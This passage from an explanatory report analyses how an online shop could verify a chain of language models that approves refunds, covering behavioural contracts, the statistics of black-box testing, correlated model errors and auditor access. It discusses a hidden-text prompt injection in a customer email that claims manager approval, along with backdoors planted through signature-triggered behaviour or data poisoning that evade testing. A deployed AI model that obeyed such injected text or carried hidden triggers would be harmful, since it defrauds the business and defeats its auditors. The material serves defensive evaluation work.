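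Marking a clause as hard doesn't make a model obey it either. In tests of seven models over 1,980 sessions, compliance with hard clauses ranged from 88% to 100%. Bhardwaj suggests a p of at least 0.99 for safety-critical uses. If the whole refund system only just met that standard on each claim, it could make 100 wrong payments in 10,000 claims, five times what R3 allows.

Bhardwaj also proves that two contracts compose if four conditions hold. The first agent's output must have the type the second expects, and must satisfy the second's preconditions. The second agent's rules must not forbid anything the first's permit. And if the first agent has to recover from a violation, the result must still be acceptable input for the second. To multiply the agents' probabilities of success, the theorem needs a fifth condition, that the agents succeed or fail independently once the handoff is in order.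 Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) found in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* that this assumption is badly wrong for two copies of the same model.

Xiao and colleagues keep probability out of their contracts. Their system, ContrAgent, checks only an agent's tool calls, which are the requests a model makes to have other software do something. A contract is a rule about the order of these calls, built from simple tests such as whether the agent has called a certain tool, how often, and with what number. In one example, the agent must have approval before it makes a refund, and the refund cannot exceed 42 dollars. If the agent has approval but tries to refund 50 dollars, ContrAgent blocks the call before any money moves. Each contract also separates tests of the agent's actions from tests of its surroundings, so a report can show whether the agent broke its guarantee or someone else broke the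 assumption.

On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, an unguarded Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 91% of the permitted tasks but correctly held back on only 32% of the forbidden ones. With the procedures in its prompt, it held back on 94% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of the permitted ones. With ContrAgent, it completed 90% of the permitted tasks and held back on 98% of the forbidden ones. When the researchers switched to a weaker model, the rate of holding back on forbidden tasks fell to 45% with the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent, because ContrAgent's verdicts don't depend on the model.

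These results are impressive for rules that show up in tool calls, but those are the only rules ContrAgent enforces. In a test on recorded prompt injections, most of the attacks it missed involved no malicious call. In the other 18% of misses, the attacker had steered the agent into a call whose arguments were all legitimate values. The hidden text in the kettle email is an attack of this second kind, since it would produce a refund to a real customer for a real order. Xiao and colleagues also leave composing contracts between agents to future work.

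### Scores and layers

*Composable Assurance for AI Alignment* (Zhao, 2026) starts from test results instead of rules. The basic unit of its Composable Assurance Framework is a record with six parts: an identifier for the property, a description in words, the metric, the measured value, the evidence (including a cryptographic fingerprint of the exact item tested) and the context of the measurement. The context serves partly as an assumption, because the value is valid only under those conditions. When developers combine components, the framework computes a new record from the existing ones, and a policy can block the release if a value is too low.

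The weak point is the rules for combining values, which the user chooses and nobody proves correct. In Zhao's chatbot example, a collection of 8,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.95 is combined with 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and a weighted average gives 0.92. This average is correct for the documents, but it doesn't account for how often users will ask about the less accurate 2,000. In another example, two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote together, and the framework conservatively gives the pair the lower score, 0.6. But if the pair is right only when both models are right, and they fail on different inputs, its score is 0.4. For qualities that are hard to measure, Zhao proposes a digitally signed review by a human expert, which the policy can require alongside the numbers.

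Bensalem and colleagues argue that no single safeguard can be enough for an agent that acts in the world, because the facts needed to judge its safety become available at different times. Their example is a care robot told to visit three rooms. One layer checks the plan against the rules before the robot looks at anything. A second checks whether the robot is certified for the present situation, and blocks the visit to a room where a clinical procedure is under way. A third limits speed and force while the robot moves. Each layer's guarantee serves as the next layer's assumption, and each guarantee holds with some probability.

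The number three comes from robots, whose arms need force limits that a refund system doesn't, but the point about timing is more general. The shop can compare a proposed refund with the price before it pays, but it can't find out whether the kettle is broken until the customer sends it back, if ever. A contract clause about the kettle's condition therefore can't work as a check before payment, however carefully it is worded.

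Bensalem and colleagues also propose "robust contracts", in which a small violation of an assumption would weaken the guarantee by no more than a proportional amount, instead of voiding it. This requires a measure of how far one behavior is from another. Engineers have such measures for speeds and times, but the researchers acknowledge that nobody has a suitable one for meaning. Counting changed characters would not work, because the emails "my kettle arrived broken" and "my kettle arrived, broker" differ by only one letter and a comma but mean different things.

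### Contracts for Assessor and Reviewer

The shop can now write contracts for its two central models. It can fill in the probabilities a and r only after testing the models from outside.

| Component | Clause | Can a program check it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessor assumes | The form is complete and its order number belongs to this customer | Yes, against the shop's records |
| Assessor assumes | The form reports the customer's claims as claims and contains no decisions reserved for staff | No |
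| Assessor guarantees | The amount is a number from 0 to 500 euros, or the claim goes to a member of staff | Yes |
| Assessor guarantees | The amount is no higher than the price paid | Yes, against the shop's records |
| Assessor guarantees | With probability at least a, the amount is justified under the refund rules | No |
| Reviewer assumes | The amount is no higher than the price paid | Yes, but only by code that can see the record |
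| Reviewer assumes | The form reports the customer's claims as claims and contains no decisions reserved for staff | No |
| Reviewer guarantees | The answer is either "approve" or "refuse" | Yes |
| Reviewer guarantees | With probability at least r, it refuses an amount that is not justified | No |

A few lines of ordinary code between the components can enforce every clause marked "yes", so the shop doesn't have to trust any model to follow those clauses. If Assessor proposes "about forty euros" or 4,000 euros for a toaster, the code rejects the proposal before Reviewer sees it.

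A program cannot reliably check the clause "the amount is justified." Suppose the rules grant a full refund for goods that arrive unusable, and a customer complains that a kettle has a chipped spout. Somebody has to decide whether the kettle is unusable. If the shop could write a program that made such decisions reliably, it would use that program instead of subscribing to Assessor. The clauses that no program can check are largely the ones the shop bought the models to handle.

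The shop can shrink such a clause, though, by requiring Assessor to name the refund rule it applied and quote the sentence in the form that satisfies that rule. A program can then check that the rule exists, that the form contains the sentence, and that the amount is what the rule prescribes for an item at that price. That leaves only the question of whether "the spout is chipped" amounts to "unusable", which a person can answer in seconds.

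A contract can also allow several outcomes instead of a single right answer. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a contract defines a class of acceptable outcomes and a procedure for grading each run. Acceptable outcomes can include declining to decide or passing the case to someone else. For the chipped spout, the shop might accept a partial refund of 10 to 20 euros, a full refund, or a referral to staff.

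That suits the vagueness of the refund rules but conflicts with R4. One customer could receive 10 euros and another 40 for identical spouts, and both runs would satisfy the contract. Narrowing the class would reduce the differences without solving the problem. None of the contracts above that consist of an assumption and a guarantee about single behaviors can require two runs to match. R2 and R4 both compare runs, so the shop cannot state either in full in such a contract.

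## Testing a contract from the outside

The auditor fills in the two probabilities in the contracts for Assessor and Reviewer by sending trial claims to the models and judging their answers. R3, which allows at most 1 wrong payment in 500 claims, requires the same kind of evidence about the whole system. Suppose the auditor runs trial claims through all four models and the payment code, with transfers switched off, and finds no wrong payment. The strength of this evidence depends on how many trials the auditor ran and where the claims came from.

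### What a clean record shows

Let p be the probability that a claim leads to a wrong payment, and suppose that the trials are independent and come from the same mix as real claims. The probability that n trials in a row all go right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The auditor wants the largest p at which a clean record would still happen 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the auditor can therefore state with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

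For R3, 3/n has to be at most 1/500, so the auditor needs about 1,500 clean trials. To show a rate of at most one in a million, the auditor would need about 3 million. The 95% means that if the true rate were above 3/n, fewer than 5% of such test series would come out clean. The 95% is not the probability that this particular refund system is good enough.

A good system can easily fail the test. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, half of what R3 allows, 1,500 trials will include no wrong payments only 22% of the time. The auditor can allow one wrong payment, but then needs about 2,370 trials to support the same claim. The auditor has to choose between these plans before testing. Someone who keeps adding trials until the system passes has more than a 5% chance of passing one that breaks R3.

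Testing the models separately takes more trials than it seems to, because Reviewer's contract specifies how often it refuses unjustified amounts, and only those count as trials. If Assessor is wrong on 1 claim in 100, then 10,000 trial claims produce about 100 unjustified proposals, and even 100 correct refusals show only that Reviewer misses at most about 3%. The auditor could invent more unjustified proposals, but these may be easier to spot than Assessor's own mistakes. Both models may also fail on the same claims, so their separate rates would not show whether R3 holds, and testing the whole system is more direct.

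Staff also have to decide whether each trial payment was right. If each decision takes five minutes, 1,500 claims take 125 hours and 3 million take 250,000 hours, or about 140 years of full-time work. If staff notice only 80% of wrong payments, the auditor needs 1,875 clean trials instead of 1,500.

### Rates too low to test

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered aircraft software that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A program that just meets this limit runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A tester running one copy would wait an average of more than 1.1 million years to see the first failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel.

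Butler and Finelli also examined whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how a program's failure rate falls as programmers remove its bugs. For one experimental program, the trend implied that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and revises it with evidence. They found that for an observer with no useful prior belief, a program that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next t hours. An observer can claim much more than that only if they already believed it before testing. In their example, someone who tests a program for 1,000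 hours without failure and wants even odds that it will run for a million more must have started with essentially that belief.

In conventional engineering, such a belief can be justified because a design is simple or differs only slightly from one that has worked for years. The shop has no comparable grounds for believing anything about Assessor, because it doesn't know the design or how much the provider has changed it since the last version.

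The refund system is easier to test than an aircraft in one respect, because a shop can run thousands of trial claims at once. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. They calculated that if a system received one input a month and testers could try ten a second, they could reach the one-in-a-billion range in 16 days. Machine time is therefore unlikely to be the obstacle for the shop.

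Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, and said that faster computers had moved the limit. But once tests are easy to run, they argued, other doubts matter more, such as whether the "test oracle" can be trusted. The oracle is the procedure that decides if an answer is correct, which for refunds is the staff member who has five minutes per claim.

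### Inputs that come from other models

The rule of three also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability is always specific to a particular environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another.

In a chain, a model's environment consists largely of other models. The forms Assessor receives contain all of Reader's quirks and mistakes. If Assessor's provider tests it on forms that people have prepared carefully, the provider is testing it under conditions that will never occur at the shop.

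Suppose Assessor gets 1 in 1,000 ordinary forms wrong, but 1 in 5 of the forms in which Reader has mixed up two orders. The provider's test set has no such forms, so the provider publishes an error rate of 0.1%. If Reader mixes up two orders in 2% of the shop's claims, Assessor's error rate there is

0.98 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.2 ≈ 0.005

or 0.5%, five times the published figure, although the provider reported its results honestly. The shop would also get a new figure if it replaced Reader and left Assessor alone.

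If the auditor knows about the mixed-up forms, they can easily correct for them by measuring the error rate on each type of form and weighting it by how common that type is at the shop. The auditor can also avoid the problem by starting every trial with a real email and running the whole chain, so that each model receives what it would receive in use. But the mix of emails can change after the tests, and the auditor may not know which types matter.

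### A condition that is rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how badly such a change can mislead an evaluator. It considers a model that behaves badly only under a condition that the evaluator cannot observe and that is rare in tests but common in use. One of its examples is a self-driving car tested on few snowy roads and then sold to someone who lives where it always snows. For the shop, the condition might be that the item was a gift, so the person claiming the refund is not the person who paid. Trial claims collected in summer would include hardly any gifts, while claims in early January would include many.

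Srivastava's result uses four quantities:

- m is the number of tests.
- ε is the probability that a test input meets the condition.
- δ is the probability that an input in real use meets it.
- L is the gap in average loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, between inputs that meet the condition and inputs that do not.

A passive evaluator draws the m tests at random from the test inputs, looks at the model's outputs, and estimates the average loss in real use. The model may be a safe one, or an unsafe one that behaves identically except when the condition holds. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, the expected error on at least one of these two models is no smaller than

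(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

The last factor is the probability that no test meets the condition. When none does, the evaluator sees the same results from both models. Their true risks are at least δL apart, so any estimate is off by at least δL/2 for one of them. If a coin toss decides which model the evaluator receives, there is a one-in-two chance that it is that one, which halves the figure again.

Suppose 1 in 10,000 trial claims concerns a gift, the auditor runs 1,000 trials, and 10% of January claims concern gifts. Let L be 1, so that every gift claim leads to a wrong payment and no other claim does. The auditor has a 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ chance, or about 9.5%, of seeing at least one gift claim. The bound is 0.025 × 0.905, or about 0.023. In the worst case, any estimate of the rate of wrong payments will be off by more than two percentage points on average, over ten times the 0.2% that R3 allows.

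The auditor will probably see no failures in 1,000 trials and conclude from the rule of three that at most 0.3% of claims go wrong. This bound is correct for the summer claims, whose true failure rate is 0.01%. In January, 1,000 claims in 10,000 go wrong, while R3 permits only 20.

More tests help only when m gets close to 1/ε. By the rule of three, the auditor needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one gift claim. The auditor cannot calculate this number in advance for a condition nobody has thought of.

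### Testers who choose their questions

An experienced tester does not draw inputs at random. If an answer looks odd, the next question follows it up. Srivastava's second result covers such adaptive evaluators. The unsafe model in this case has trigger inputs scattered by a random hash function, which assigns a number to every input in a way that shows no pattern. Whatever the evaluator asks next, it has the same small chance ε of hitting a trigger, so the chance of a hit in m questions is at most mε. The worst-case expected error is then at least

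(εL / 4) × (1 − mε)

With the shop's numbers, this is about 0.00002, a thousand times smaller than the passive bound. It is so small because triggers scattered in this way are, on average, as rare in use as in tests, so the harm that the evaluator overlooks is also rare. The theorem therefore gives little reason to doubt a tester who looks for conditions that will be common in use. A tester who thinks of gifts will expose the fault with the first gift claim.

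This kind of testing is good at finding faults but does not measure how often they occur. If the system mishandles 10 of 50 handpicked claims, the auditor cannot infer a 20% error rate, because the mix of claims in the test differs from the mix the system receives in use.

To get a condition that is common in use but out of reach even for adaptive testers, Srivastava has to assume that somebody hides it with cryptography, in this case a trapdoor one-way function. Such a function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. The model misbehaves only if an input contains both a value and the result of applying the function to it. In actual use, someone who knows the secret can add a matching value to every input, while a tester without it has almost no chance of producing a match. The proof also requires that the tester cannot run the function forwards, since a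 tester who could would pick one value and compute the other.

### What inspection adds in Srivastava's comparison

Srivastava contrasts these limits with a white-box evaluator, who can look inside the model. This evaluator uses a probe, a program that reads the model's internal state and guesses whether the hidden condition holds. The probe's quality γ is the share of triggered inputs it flags plus the share of other inputs it passes, minus 1, so a perfect probe has γ = 1 and a useless one has γ = 0. To estimate the risk in use to within t, with a probability of error of at most η, it is enough to have

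(18 / γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

samples of real use and the same number of test inputs. Since ε does not appear in this formula, the rarity of the condition in tests no longer seems to matter.

But the comparison is uneven, because only the white-box evaluator receives samples of real use. With a perfect probe, a tolerance of two percentage points and a 5% chance of error, the formula gives a sample size of about 247,000. An auditor with samples of real claims could ignore the model's internals and just judge the payments. About 4,600 claims would then be enough by Hoeffding's inequality, the standard result from which Srivastava derives the formula. Most of the advantage therefore comes from access to real claims, which the shop already has.

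### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is hidden behavior that someone plants in a model to trigger later. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim et al., 2022) showed how a dishonest trainer can plant one that no feasible amount of testing will reveal. The results concern models trained on labeled examples, such as classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Reviewer also sorts inputs when it answers "approve" or "refuse", but it is a language model, and the paper's proofs, which apply to particular training methods, do not cover it.

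Their black-box construction uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The trainer adds a signature check to an honest model. If small details of an input encode a valid signature, the model gives the answer the trainer wants, and otherwise it behaves as before. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to see any difference. If Reviewer had such a backdoor, it could pass 1,500 trials or 3 million, and whoever held the key could still get any proposed refund approved.

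Looking inside the model is not always enough either. In some simple models built on randomly chosen features, the researchers planted backdoors that are undetectable even to someone with the complete weights and training data. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers.

All of this depends on certain problems being hard to solve. The black-box construction needs a secure signature scheme. One white-box construction assumes that nobody can efficiently solve "continuous learning with errors", which is related to the lattice problems behind much of modern cryptography. Another assumes the same of sparse principal component analysis, which involves searching noisy data for a pattern that depends on only a few of the variables. Nobody has proved that any of these problems is hard. Cryptographers trust such assumptions because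 attempts to break them have failed. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that this kind of stress-testing makes cryptography stronger.

AI models made some of those attempts much more serious in late 2026. On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattices with results found by an internal version of its model Claude. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one describes a new quantum attack on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the American standards for encryption and signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The other three support the security of lattice cryptography. The attack is far from practical. According to *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026), the internet company Cloudflare estimates it needs billions of error-corrected quantum bits, while current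 machines have thousands. Earlier in the year, another paper claimed a fast quantum algorithm for a problem closely connected to lattices, but *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?* (fprox) points to a refutation.

Separately, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on December 5 that their researchers had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet today. They did not name the algorithms, but said that the post-quantum standards are unaffected. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* summarizes the argument of one cryptographer, who infers that the weakness concerns 256-bit elliptic curves, which many current signatures use.

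Even if that is right, the black-box backdoor still works, because a dishonest trainer can pick any signature scheme that remains secure, including ML-DSA. The lattice-based assumption also still holds against all existing computers. None of the published findings concerns sparse principal component analysis.

These constructions require a trainer who controls the model. An outsider who can only slip bad examples into the training data is in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves this for backdoors whose trigger rule reaches the model only through the labels on those examples. If training can install the rule from labeled examples, a defender with full access to the model and as many labeled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training procedure to reconstruct the rule. In tests on four language models, both sides could learn a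 rule that depended on one secret position in the input. When Kaneko chose the secret so that recovering the rule was a hard cryptographic problem, the defender could not recover it, but the attack also failed because the model never learned the backdoor.

Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule from known examples, not detecting whether a backdoor exists. It also does not apply to Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors, which the trainer plants through the random numbers or the weights instead of the labels. The theorem gives the shop some reassurance about outsiders who tamper with a provider's data, but only if the provider does the checking. Tests cannot rule out a dishonest provider, though the shop can sometimes neutralize a backdoor without finding it.

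### How much the worst cases matter

Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds come from models constructed to be as difficult as possible and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. Most providers have no reason to plant a secret signature check in a refund model. So the bounds do not show that black-box testing is useless. But to use this point in a safety argument, the auditor needs some reason to think that these four models are typical. Clean trials cannot provide one, because the worst-case models would also produce clean trials.

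The gift problem can arise without dishonesty, and the shop can address it. Srivastava's evaluator has no access to real use, but the shop receives real claims every day. It can run the chain on them while staff continue to make the decisions, and compare the results. Then ε equals δ. If 10% of January's claims concern gifts, the chance that 1,000 January claims include none about gifts is practically zero.

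That works as long as future claims resemble recent ones, but customers who want to cheat can make them different. Suppose one customer discovers that a line of white text about a manager's approval gets a full refund, and posts the trick on a forum. The share of claims with hidden text may rise from almost nothing to 10% in a week. A sample of last month's claims can't provide an upper bound on that share, because customers can choose what to send in response to the system's weaknesses.

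### Levels of access

The auditor could also ask the providers for more than answers to queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 discussion of AI auditing, treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it provides concrete evidence about the specific system being audited. Auditors can query an AI system as often as they like, and the method works regardless of how the system is built. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice, but this is true at most for the inputs the auditor tried, and only if the provider serves the same model to auditors and customers.

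Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should have access to a model's weights and internal activity. They also call for "outside-the-box" access, which includes documentation, training data and the results of the developer's own tests. A provider could supply much of this outside-the-box information without giving away the model.

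| Access | What it lets the auditor do | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs and outputs | Measure failure rates on any claims the auditor can collect or write | Conditions missing from the tests, and backdoors that need a secret key |
| Token probabilities | See how close a right answer came to being a wrong one | The same conditions and backdoors |
| Training records and internal test results | Compare the provider's test inputs with the shop's claims, and aim new tests at the gaps | Whether the records are complete and true |
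| Weights and internal activity | Search more efficiently for bad inputs, retrain the model to bring out hidden behavior, and use probes | Faults that nobody knows how to look for, and some planted backdoors |

For the refund system, the third row may be the most useful for what it requires. If Assessor's provider disclosed that its test set had no forms with mixed-up orders, the auditor would know not to rely on the published 0.1%. The records would also give the auditor some grounds for the prior belief that Littlewood and Strigini found indispensable for strong claims. But the provider has to keep such records and agree to share them, and somebody has to be able to check that they are true.

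### Forecasting rare behavior

Testers may be able to forecast rare failures without waiting for them to happen. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, study each query's elicitation probability, which is the probability that the query produces a particular bad behavior. A query with a probability of one in 10,000 may still give a harmless answer every time a tester tries it. They found that the largest of these probabilities in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so they could use a small set to forecast when bad behavior would appear in a set up to 1,000 times larger. At that ratio, an auditor with 3,000 trial claims could make a forecast for 3 million.

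Token probabilities make rare failures much easier to measure. If Reviewer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of approving a certain unjustified refund, an auditor who sees only its answers would have to repeat the same request about 1,000 times, on average, to see one approval. If the auditor can also see the probability that Reviewer assigns to the word "approve", a single request is enough to learn that chance.

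Such a forecast is weaker than the bound from the rule of three, because it relies on the trend continuing beyond the data. It also needs test queries that resemble real ones, and a slightly raised probability of bad answers that can be detected before any appear. Srivastava's unsafe model shows no such increase, because it behaves exactly like the safe one on every input that does not meet the condition. In the gift example, more than nine out of ten sets of 1,000 summer claims contain no gift, so the auditor would usually have nothing to extrapolate from.

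## Combining failure rates when components fail together

Suppose testing has given the auditor a failure rate for each of the four models. To judge R3, the auditor has to combine these into one rate for the whole system, and the calculation depends on how the components are connected. If every step has to succeed, each extra component adds a way to fail. If one component checks another, the extra component should remove some failures. When failures tend to coincide, the system fails less often in the first arrangement than it would if failures were independent, and more often in the second.

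### When every step must succeed

If the steps of a chain fail independently and step i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the whole chain succeeds with probability

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, a chain of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At p = 0.99, this is 0.96 for 4 steps and 0.37 for 100. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula to calculate that a chain's chance of success falls to s after ln s / ln p steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, and one that gets 99.9% right has an even chance of completing 693. A gain of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show in a test of single steps, therefore makes the chain ten times as long.

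Even if the steps don't fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is at most the sum of their failure rates. This is known as the union bound. For four steps that each fail 1% of the time, the bound is 4%, while the product rule, which assumes independence, gives 3.94%. Dropping the assumption therefore changes the result very little when the sum is small. But for 100 such steps, the sum is 100%, so the bound gives no information.

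The Fréchet bounds give the whole range of possibilities:

max(0, p₁ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₘ)

The lower end of the range is the union bound in another form. The chain's success rate falls to this level when each failure occurs in a different run. It reaches the upper end when the failures overlap as much as possible, so that the chain fails only as often as its least reliable component. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that the lower end is zero whenever the average success rate of the m components is 1 − 1/m or less. For example, four components that each succeed 75% of the time may never all succeed in the same run.

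For two steps, the true rate at which both succeed equals the product of their individual success rates plus the covariance of the two successes. When the steps tend to succeed together, the covariance is positive, so multiplying underestimates the true rate and does not undermine a safety claim. The auditor can make the product exact by measuring each step only on runs where all the earlier steps succeeded.

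### When one component checks another

R3 depends on the other arrangement, since Reviewer is there to catch Assessor's mistakes. Suppose Assessor proposes a wrong amount for 2% of claims, including the cases where it was misled by Reader's form. In a separate test, the auditor plants errors in correct proposals, and Reviewer misses 5% of them. A wrong payment requires both a wrong proposal and Reviewer's approval. If Reviewer is no more likely to miss Assessor's own errors than planted ones, the rate of wrong payments is

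0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001

or 0.1%, half of what R3 allows. But the auditor has not measured how often Reviewer misses Assessor's own errors, and the result depends heavily on that number.

| Share of Assessor's own errors that Reviewer misses | Wrong payments in 10,000 claims | Does the system meet R3 (at most 20)? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, the same as for planted errors | 10 | Yes |
| 10% | 20 | Only just |
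| 60% | 120 | No, six times the limit |
| 100% | 200 | No, ten times the limit |

Assessor's error rate and Reviewer's score on planted errors are the same in every row. Without a joint measurement, the auditor can say only that the rate of wrong payments is between 0 and 2%. Reviewer may be catching most of the errors, but it adds nothing to what the auditor can guarantee.

The 5% figure is probably too optimistic, because planted errors may be easier to spot than Assessor's own. Assessor and Reviewer are both language models reading the same form, so Reviewer may accept a wrong amount for the same reason Assessor produced it.

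However, measuring the joint failure rate takes as many claims as testing R3 directly on the whole system. To show that Reviewer misses at most 10% of Assessor's own errors, the auditor needs to see it catch about 30 of them without a miss, and Assessor has to process about 1,500 claims to produce that many.

### Programs written independently

Software engineers argued about this problem decades ago when they debated N-version programming. Several people separately write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and a voter accepts the majority's output. Engineers took the idea from hardware, where spare parts work well because parts usually wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that this does not automatically hold for software. Programs fail because of design mistakes,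 and a second version helps only to the extent that its mistakes show up on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The researchers told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. The researchers then ran all the versions on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program.

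Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But their failures were not independent. If they had been, two or more versions would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), and the actual number was 1,255. On some inputs, eight versions failed at once.

The students had not copied from each other. When the researchers asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, the answers were "surprisingly similar". Eckhardt and Lee had already shown in 1985 what such shared difficulty does to the arithmetic. Let θ(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen programmer's version fails on input x. A single version then fails on a random input with probability E[θ], the average of θ over all inputs. Two versions written in complete isolation both fail with probability

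E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate we would expect if the components failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard.

Even a small share of hard inputs can make the second term dominate. Suppose 4% of refund claims are hard, and a model gets half of those wrong but makes no errors on the rest, for an overall error rate of 2%. If two such models err independently on the hard claims, both will be wrong on a quarter of them, or 1% of all claims. Multiplying their overall error rates would predict only 0.04%. The second model gets half of the claims the first gets wrong wrong too, despite being right on 98% of claims overall.

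Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misstating what the experiment had done. Shape of Code reports that in June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus reproduced the result with coding agents instead of human programmers. They gave the same specification to agents from five vendors, which wrote 23 versions in each of three programming languages. They discarded the 21 versions that failed the acceptance test and ran the others on a million inputs. In Pascal, two or more versions failed together on 426 inputs, compared with 6 expected if versions failed independently. In Rust it was 424 compared with 6, and in Python 424 compared with 57.

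All the versions in both experiments came from one specification, which may have caused some of the common mistakes. According to Shape of Code, there is no known published study that separates this effect from other causes. Even if the specification did cause some of the mistakes, that would not reassure the shop, because Assessor and Reviewer also work from the same refund rules and form.

Independence between failures is hardest to show for life-critical software, where engineers would most like to rely on it. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates such software requires, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to replace an experiment.

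### Errors that language models share

Language models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from the Helm leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33%. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice.

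Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Even after the researchers controlled for those factors, pairs of more accurate models shared more of their errors. A shop that replaces both models with better ones will probably see fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors may get past Reviewer.

The 60% is how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong. Both numbers matter if Reviewer works out its own amount and compares it with Assessor's, because the comparison misses an error only when both models arrive at the same wrong amount. Multiple-choice questions may exaggerate this agreement, since examiners write wrong options to be tempting.

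Shared errors can also make tests unreliable. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade other models and found that the grader overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake. An auditor who uses a language model instead of staff to judge the 1,500 trial payments could therefore find no violations in a system that breaks R3.

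Forecasting provides weaker evidence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, for the probability of "yes" on 568 questions whose answers had since become known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. For human forecasters, Spiro cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3.

However, some of this correlation comes from how Spiro defines error, which is the forecast minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Two forecasters who always answer 50% would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any mistaken belief. The correlation of 0.77 does show that averaging the three models' forecasts would cancel little of their error, but it does not measure how many misconceptions they share.

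*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) is the study closest to Reviewer's job. It compares ordinary language models with "decision models", which return only a probability for each permitted verdict, on grading work such as essays and chemistry answers against a list of criteria. When a decision model called Jev was wrong and most confident, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, while independent errors would have produced 50.3%. The researchers had expected such different designs to err in different places.

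More expensive language models repeated the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two-stage systems that pass only uncertain verdicts to a second judge. Even with the best possible threshold for "uncertain", these systems were at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. An "error" here is a disagreement with human ratings. The raters may have followed unwritten conventions that no model could know, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of the criteria. The refund rules could leave the same kind of gap if the shop's staff interpret "unusable" by an unwritten custom.

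### Changing the second model

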